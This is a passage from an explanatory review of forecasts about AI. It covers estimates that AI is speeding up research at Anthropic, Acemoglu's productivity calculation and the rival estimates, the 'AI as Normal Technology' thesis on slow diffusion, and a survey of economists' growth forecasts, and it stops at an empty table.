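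A speed-up of 1.7 or 2 may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it implies a much larger effect on researchers. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI researchers do not directly speed up. If overall progress has doubled, the software side must therefore have sped up by more, perhaps two to three times. Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, its rate is proportional to

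√(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling or tripling the rate of progress with the same computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that it now takes ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public figures are less decisive. Other ways of analysing Anthropic's scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. If 1.4 were right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. METR suggested that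 Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but makes two further objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). First, METR ruled out faster growth in training runs as a major cause, but Anthropic may also have had much more computing power for experiments. In Cotra's formula, four times as much would double the rate of software progress with no help from AI. Second, an AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data it needs to master other fields. METR studied only AI research, so its findings should not change the mind of anyone who already expected a lack of data to stall progress in other fields.

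### The November forecasts

The November update reports that all its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AGI will arrive before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, but one, based on how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work, gives mid-2028.

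They also reran their main model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This result deserves less weight than the simpler estimates because it comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched an outcome very unlikely under the model. The date moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

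Other forecasters also changed their dates. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of the revisions were months overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about their own progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

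Greenblatt had also changed his mind before November, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he now expected faster progress in 2026. He had thought AI could handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's if the results were easy to check and the work needed no new ideas, but the true factor seemed to be about 20. Even so, according to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. One of his doubts after GPT-5 also can't be tested yet. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected Anthropic's forecast to be clearly false by the middle of 2027.

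### Good updating or a weak model

Frequent revisions can be reasonable, because forecasters should update when they learn something relevant, and for most of these revisions the authors cited evidence that other people had produced. The changes were also small compared with the uncertainty they stated. In August Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Some of the shift to later dates in 2025 was almost automatic, since a median tends to move later as time passes without the event happening. From November 2020 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030. Over much the same period, Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2031 and then to 2035.

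The authors moved their dates in the same direction three times during 2026, which is a mild sign that they moved too little each time, as Mowshowitz complains. Forecasters who use all their evidence cannot predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. The sign is only mild because three revisions would all go the same way by chance one time in four.

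A forecasting error is stronger evidence against the model. In December 2025 the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Judging by METR's November 2026 estimate, they lowered it far too much. Outcomes with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, but this one came within three months and concerned the process that drives the whole forecast. The agreement between the three methods in August was also weaker support than it seemed, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. The authors have looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion.

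A simpler model might not have done better. The group's model has 33 adjustable parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) used eight and arrived at late 2032 for almost complete automation of AI research. Human judgement did not reliably correct the model's mistakes either. In April 2025 the old model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. Lifland distrusted the model and chose 2030. By August 2026 he thought his later date had been the better one, so he again chose a later date than the model's, but METR's evidence then pointed towards an earlier date.

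## Daron Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains

Even if AI has sped up research at Anthropic as much as METR estimates, the wider economy may change little for years. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known forecast of this kind. He calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. TFP rises when an economy produces more from the same amount of labour and capital. American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947.

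Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, got the figure by multiplying a few published estimates, so anyone who doubts it can change an input and see what happens. (The first draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) excerpted, had 0.71%.)

### The calculation

Suppose haircuts make up 1% of the economy and barbers find a way to give them at 10% lower cost. Productivity across the whole economy then rises by 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. Economists call this Hulten's theorem, and it works well as long as the changes are small. For AI, Acemoglu needed the share of the economy's work that AI would affect and the average saving on that work:

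TFP gain = (exposed tasks × share profitable to automate) × (labour saving × labour's share of costs)

= (20% × 23%) × (27% × 53.5%) = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

The 20% comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes.

Acemoglu estimates that firms would find it worthwhile to hand 23% of exposed tasks to AI within ten years. He took the 23% from a 2024 study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, because nobody had a comparable figure for language models.

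The 27% saving on labour is the average of results from two early experiments. In one, customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. In the other, people using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of work exposed to AI, so the saving cuts the total cost of that work by 14.4%.

GDP would rise by more than TFP because firms invest more when production becomes cheaper. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

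Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high. Both experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge, whereas much of the remaining work depends on context and has no clear measure of success. He therefore lowered his estimate to about 0.55%. He was still giving that figure in June 2026, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

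### How much depends on adoption

Changing one input at a time shows which assumption keeps the forecast so low.

| Assumption | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66% |
| AI does the labour in affected tasks for nothing | 2.5% |
| Firms use AI in every exposed task | 2.9% |
| Both | 10.7% |

Better AI adds little to productivity if firms use it for only 4.6% of work. Even if it cut the labour cost of those tasks to zero, productivity would rise by just 2.5%, less than if firms used the AI of 2023 in every exposed task. The assumption that firms will automate only 23% of exposed tasks therefore lowers the forecast more than any other input, and it also has the weakest evidence. The figure comes from computer vision, where a firm that wants a system to inspect its products usually has to pay someone to build and train it for that purpose, whereas a firm that wants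 a language model can buy a subscription.

The cost of running language models has also fallen quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, models become about sixteen times as efficient in two and a half years. But running the model may be a small part of the cost of adoption, since firms also have to reorganise work and check the results.

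### Rival estimates

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8%, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from Acemoglu's research centre, the MIT Stone Center, lists the inputs to both estimates. It also includes *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), in which Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote three scenarios for Anthropic that run to 2030.

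| Estimate | Exposed tasks | Share adopted | Saving | Labour's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

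(Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so their 80% means that costs fall by about 55%.)

Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's, their adopted share is 2.2 times his, and their saving is 1.5 times his. None of these differences is outlandish on its own, but multiplied together they produce the tenfold gap. Most of the gap comes from the share of work that AI affects (30% against 4.6%), and relatively little comes from the size of the saving.

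Anthropic's economists are close to Acemoglu in their modest scenario, which has almost the same inputs and reaches the same gain four years sooner, but their other two scenarios have much larger gains. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that GDP in 2030 would be 1.6% larger than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% larger in the substantial one and 32% larger in the extreme one, where unemployment would be nearly 12%. Korinek and colleagues offer these scenarios as illustrations, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

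MIT Sloan contrasts Acemoglu's estimate with Goldman Sachs's prediction that global GDP would rise 7% over ten years. The bank's 2023 report assumed that AI could take over about a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%. That difference is enough to explain most of the gap between the bank's 7% and his 1.1% to 1.6%. The bank also counted the output of displaced workers who find new jobs. Its ten years begin only once AI is widely used, so its forecast has no fixed deadline.

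*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other estimates. Economists at the OECD put the gain in TFP at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's formula, with his cost saving, would give that result only if AI affected between 17% and 42% of all work. The OECD model also accounts for slower growth as spending shifts towards industries that AI barely improves. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is close to Acemoglu's, with GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and only 3.7% higher by 2075.

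Newer measurements of AI's abilities give much larger results in Acemoglu's formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which tested language models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, projects an average productivity gain of 175.1%, where Acemoglu used 27%. Multiplying that by 19.9% of tasks and a 57% labour share gives an economy-wide gain of about 20%. However, this calculation treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. Someone who becomes 175% more productive does the same work in 36% of the time, which saves 64%. Using 64% lowers the economy-wide gain to 7.2%, and counting only the 23% of those tasks that Acemoglu assumed would be profitable to automate lowers it to 1.7%.

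A similar problem affects a comparison by Adhikari (2026), who found that estimates based on Anthropic's data about how people use its models were about 16 times Acemoglu's. In both approaches, AI affects work that accounts for 18–20% of wages, so Adhikari attributes the gap to speed. AI makes tasks 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast in experiments, but 9 to 12 times as fast in the usage data. However, a tenfold speed-up saves 90% of the time, which is only 3.3 times the 27% saving Acemoglu assumed. That leaves a factor of about five, which is close to the effect of omitting his 23% adoption figure, so adoption may account for more of the gap than speed does. The usage data probably also overstate the average speed-up, because people use AI for the tasks it does well.

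### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu's paper lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity. It could take over people's tasks, help them with tasks they keep, improve work that machines already do, or create new tasks. The 0.66% estimate counts only the first two, and critics object to leaving out the others more than to any of the numbers.

Acemoglu left improvements to existing machines out of his forecast because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software do. Critics reply that the technology behind chatbots also helps to train robots, steer cars and detect card fraud. Better machines for already mechanized work were an important source of growth in the late nineteenth century.

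Acemoglu accepted that new tasks could matter more than savings on old ones, but he worried that many of them would be harmful, such as producing misinformation or manipulative advertising. He estimated that such products could raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72%. He based his estimate of the harm on research on social media, and his critics see little reason to assume that new uses of AI will resemble it. He also did not estimate the value of useful new tasks.

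Faster scientific progress may be the largest omission from Acemoglu's forecast. He thought large advances of this sort were unlikely within ten years, and that judgment has held up worse than anything else in his paper. Carollo and colleagues write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development generally, citing the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. The productivity forecast could still be right, because solving the Navier–Stokes problem adds almost nothing to GDP by itself, and a new drug or material can take a decade to reach customers, by which time the ten years his forecast covers will have ended.

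Acemoglu has recently conceded much of the argument about capability. In *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he says that people must have their "head in the sand" to call AI a stochastic parrot, meaning a system that merely strings words together, and he praises its mathematical proofs. But he sees little wide adoption outside coding and says AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting". Two months earlier, he had repeated that firms would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks, and said that much larger gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubted was near. If larger gains do require that, his economic forecast depends partly on a forecast of AI capability, and most such forecasts have predicted slower progress than occurred.

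Acemoglu also said in June that new tasks are "the real pathway" to AI that complements people. He therefore agrees with his critics that new tasks are important, but he doubts that AI companies are trying to create them.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

That doubt is separate from the 0.66% estimate and much older. Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* that recent technology had focused too much on automation and too little on creating new work for people, causing demand for labour to stagnate and inequality to rise. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson extended the argument to a thousand years of history. They think that whether technology replaces workers or assists them depends on who holds power as well as on what is technically possible. Electric factories, for instance, created jobs for engineers, welders and machine operators, and strong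 unions later helped workers share in the gains.

Acemoglu and Johnson's main worry about AI is what they call "so-so automation". Suppose a company pays someone $100 to do a job and software can do it for $95. The company switches, the economy gains $5, and the worker loses $100 of paid work. If the software also does the job slightly worse, even the $5 may disappear. Their examples include unreliable self-checkout machines and poor chatbots that replace customer service agents. Acemoglu can therefore expect small productivity gains and still fear for jobs, because companies have a reason to replace workers even when software is only slightly cheaper.

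In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (2026) published in translation, Acemoglu explains why he thinks the industry prefers automation. Large technology companies, he argues, make their money from software and advertising and dominate the market enough to keep out firms with other ideas. Their leaders also tend to be preoccupied with AGI and to underrate human skill. As an alternative, he describes a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle with a lesson, so that the teacher can help them. He proposes taxing labour and capital at equal rates, because taxing wages more heavily than machines rewards firms for replacing people. He also proposes subsidies for demonstration projects and a tax on digital advertising.

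In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, says he thinks the argument rests on two false assumptions. He disputes that AI offers only small gains, citing programmers whose productivity rose by as much as 50% with an AI assistant. He also doubts that employers are short-sighted about what workers contribute. Because reorganising a business around AI is difficult and expensive, he expects firms to do it only for large gains, and rarely for a $5 saving. The rise in demand for radiologists, which Acemoglu and Johnson themselves point out, supports him. But his answer is less general than it looks, because replacing a call centre with a chatbot may need little reorganisation, and strict rules protect radiologists.

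Gans also questions whether one can sort technologies so neatly. His lecture *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?* (2025) starts from the idea that machines do a task only when their time is not worth more on another task. People can therefore keep some tasks even if machines can do every task, much as Simon argued in the 1960s. A tool that replaces a worker in one firm may free a worker in another to do something more valuable.

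Comparing similar firms that do and do not adopt AI would be one way to test the argument. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, adopters should mostly cut labour costs, and their workers should receive a smaller share of income without customers getting much more or better output. The evidence so far is mixed:

- **What firms do with AI:** Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. This counts against so-so automation, although executives have reasons to describe their firms that way.
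- **Young workers:** Karger and colleagues cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to other workers. Danish researchers found a similar decline, but it was not linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI.
- **Wages:** Another study they cite found that employment in highly exposed industries had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen.
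- **Who gets hired:** Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers in their baseline model. That is hard to square with the study of young workers.

Acemoglu observed in August that employment in customer service had barely changed. This fits his forecast of small effects but gives little support to his fear that AI will replace workers. The claim that AI could have developed differently is harder to test, because nobody can observe the tools that companies would have built under other tax laws. Comparisons between countries may eventually help. Acemoglu and Johnson say that firms in countries with stronger labour institutions made different choices about earlier technologies and still competed successfully abroad.

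The disagreement has since shifted to who should decide the direction of AI. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu argues that if AI is even half as important as people say, democratic institutions should decide, rather than experts and competing companies. Gans agrees that people at AI companies build their own preferences into the models, but he objects to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe uses because it would leave experimentation to a few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear.

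### Productivity so far

Spending on data centres has made AI look more important to the economy than its effect on productivity justifies. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculated in September 2025 that American GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of the year without this and related technology investment (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). His calculation removes the investment but still subtracts the imports that came with it, and much of the equipment is imported.

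Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effect on GDP, allowing for imports. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Interest rates in the model also rise in response to the extra demand, which holds back investment such as housing. The model's estimate is that GDP was only 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, or 0.6% higher with the accompanying rise in share prices. These are effects on demand, so they are not evidence for or against Acemoglu's forecast. Furman describes the signs of a productivity gain as "debatable and not large".

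In an essay for the think tank EIG (2026), the economist Chad Syverson discusses a recent rise in the growth rate of American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. If AI had caused all of that rise, it would be adding 0.7 percentage points a year, almost exactly Aghion and Bunel's estimate. If it had caused a tenth, it would be adding 0.07, which is Acemoglu's estimate. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. The comparison is rough because the estimates are for TFP, whereas labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment.

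The timing suggests that AI contributed little to the pickup in U.S. productivity growth, at least at first. Syverson notes that the pickup began while AI investment was still small, and when Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses unusually often after the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues also think it mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the gains. Productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national change.

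Some economists doubt that there is much of a productivity boom. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that growth of about 2.5% largely disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD goes further. He told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that by his own calculation total factor productivity is falling in 2026.

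Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, by contrast, believes productivity growth doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment in AI (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The Economist estimated 2025 growth at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average, in an article The Nightly reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Such estimates change as statisticians revise the data. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review called *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision and now sees signs of AI in the national figures.

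### What can be scored before 2034

Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs to 2034, but some of its inputs can already be checked. He expected generative AI to affect 4.6% of work after ten years. By mid-2026, it was already assisting 6.3% of American work hours, according to The FRED Blog. The two measures are not identical, but adoption seems to have passed his assumption about eight years early. His claim in the July essay is narrower, because the figure of under 5% there refers to work that AI can replace completely, which the surveys do not measure.

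His estimate that AI saves 27% of the labour on tasks where it is used has held up better. Workers reported saving 2.2% of their hours, which is about a third of the hours in which they used AI. But his inputs together imply that AI should eventually save only 1.2% of labour (4.6% × 27%), less than workers already report. If all the time they reported saving became extra output, TFP would already be about 1.2% higher, nearly twice his ten-year total, though part of that gain came before he made the forecast.

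Much of the time saved by using AI probably does not become output. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour checking it or go home. Baslandze and colleagues found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. In July, Furman put AI's contribution since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point. Acemoglu expected AI to raise GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, so even that cautious guess would be a third to a half of his total in less than a quarter of the time.

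Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% will probably prove too low, because firms took up AI faster than he assumed and its abilities have grown well beyond those in the two experiments. His broader prediction of no rapid surge in productivity has been right so far. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) found limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment, despite the excitement in financial markets. National statistics cannot yet distinguish a gain of 0.07 points a year from one of 0.3, but they should be able to rule out the largest estimates sooner. By the end of 2030, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.4% at Acemoglu's rate, about 4.5% at Aghion and Bunel's, and 13.4% in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

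## Forecasts that AI would spread slowly through the economy

Acemoglu's forecast is low mainly because he assumed that firms would adopt AI slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains more fully why firms might do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology keeps improving quickly.

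### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives examples. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals then adopt the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Diffusion takes longest because organisations, habits and laws have to change before people can make full use of the technology.

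At the first stage, researchers concentrate on popular ideas and run short of chips and money. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would still hold without these limits, because the later stages have their own.

Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because they had to practise on real roads. Progress is also slow because much of what a company's employees know is not written down, so an AI system cannot read it.

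Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and find that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing could partly reflect the doctor's own diagnosis.

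The last limit is reorganisation. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the common argument that AI will spread faster than electricity because ChatGPT reached 100 million users so quickly. They wrote that trying an app is different from changing how one works, and that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

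Another of their examples gives weaker support to their argument that AI will spread slowly. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. So at least one barrier that looked like slow human habit was a badly designed menu for choosing models. Hospitals and banks will be harder to change, but the example shows that better products can remove some of the limits on adoption.

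### Which of their claims can be checked

Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their predictions and call their central thesis "a very weak claim". They also say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it. This is consistent because the thesis is about diffusion, but it also means that no capability result alone can refute it. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* was similarly vague, predicting only that adoption would be "far slower" than others expected.

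Some of the other claims in *AI 2027* are easier to test. It predicted that the world in 2027 would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". With a few weeks to go, this describes national output and employment well, but it poorly describes mathematics and research at the leading AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled teams already forecast about as well as the randomness of events allows. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for the best possible Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to think they have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were comparing AI with trained teams who have data and computers,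 whose abilities don't depend only on biology. Brier scores could settle the forecasting dispute if both sides first agreed on what "meaningfully" means and which tools the human team may use.

Their weakest prediction concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the guide they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to it, and conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. Fourteen months later, METR credited AI with most of the speed-up at Anthropic. "Nowhere close" is no longer accurate, though Anthropic does not yet run without human researchers.

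### Replies and the 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, beginning with slow diffusion. It describes them as saying that people will be too worried about safety to use AI, perhaps for decades. This is only part of their argument, because even a firm with no safety worries has to reorganise its work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is correct.

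Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a more useful difference between the two camps. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think each advance depends on feedback from real-world use. METR's findings support *AI 2027* on this point, at least for AI research, since Anthropic sped up without waiting for other industries to change. They don't show that AI can learn medicine or management this way.

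In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their argument about jobs in *AI as Normal Technology* and discussed the journalist Derek Thompson, who had come to agree with part of their view. Thompson agreed with them about the economy, where growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought AI's dangers were far from normal. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They would rather strengthen defences, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids, than restrict which models companies may release.

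### What economists expected

Karger, who ran the 2022 tournament, tested a similar idea with colleagues by asking people what they would expect if AI did improve rapidly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took participants about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers, which changed the results little.

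Participants gave a probability to each of three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. The average economist gave 39% to slow, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters gave 13% to rapid progress, and the public gave it 18%. Participants then forecast the economy, first without assuming any level of progress and then assuming each level in turn.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts (industry and policy) | Superforecasters | Public |
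|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

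The economists' ordinary forecast is for growth of 2.5%, barely above the recent average of 2.4%, although most official and private forecasters expect only about 2%. To explain why they expect growth to stay so close to the recent average, the economists most often cited the slow spread of earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers. Even if AI progress is rapid, they expect the American economy in 2050 to be only 25% larger than in their ordinary forecast. Economists and AI experts combined expect rapid progress to raise growth to about 4% by the late 2040s.

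Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62% in February 2026 and would fall regardless of AI as the population ages. The economists expect it to be 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. The difference of 4.2 percentage points among 270 million people is about 11 million workers, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million.

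Yet the economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050 under rapid progress, far below the level Amodei has warned of, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. They are much less sure of these forecasts than the medians suggest. Their combined forecasts give about a one in seven chance that rapid progress would push labor force participation below 45% by 2050.

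Economists and the public differed far more in their views on policy than in their forecasts. Only 14% of economists supported guaranteeing a job to everyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72% of them supported.

### Disagreement about effects, not timelines

Suppose one economist forecasts growth of 2.4% and another 3.6%. They may disagree only about how fast AI will progress. For example, both may expect growth of 6% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slower, while the first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the second 40%. They could also make the same two forecasts while disagreeing only about AI's effect on the economy. Both may give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect growth of 2% without it, while the first expects rapid progress to bring growth of 3% and the second 6%.

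The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that real disputes are mostly like the first case. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread. For this calculation they combined slow and moderate progress.

| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
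| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy at a given level of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the economy at a given level | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which level will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely each level is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement between economists is about what capable AI would do to the economy. The other groups showed the same pattern.

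Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of less than 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The share for timelines is tiny because this disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts. They typically expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress would bring growth of 30% a year, as some writers have suggested it could, the same move would add nearly four points.

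The "rapid" category has no upper limit, so it may also hide some disagreement about AI. One person might picture AI that only just qualifies while another pictures superintelligence. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because participants' written explanations showed that they mostly imagined similar systems. That is reasonable for this sample, but the survey probably included few people who expect superintelligence within a year or two, so its results are weak evidence about those people's dispute with economists.

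New AI capabilities may not bring the two sides closer, because they seem to disagree about more than timelines. In February 2026 the researchers put some of the same questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, yet also forecast growth of 2.5%. These were mostly different economists, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that an economist persuaded that AGI will arrive in 2027 would also need to be persuaded that firms will use it quickly and that displaced workers will not find other work.

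### The three scenarios and AI in late 2026

In the survey, AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people can. The table compares the main items in each scenario with AI's abilities four years before the deadline.

| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
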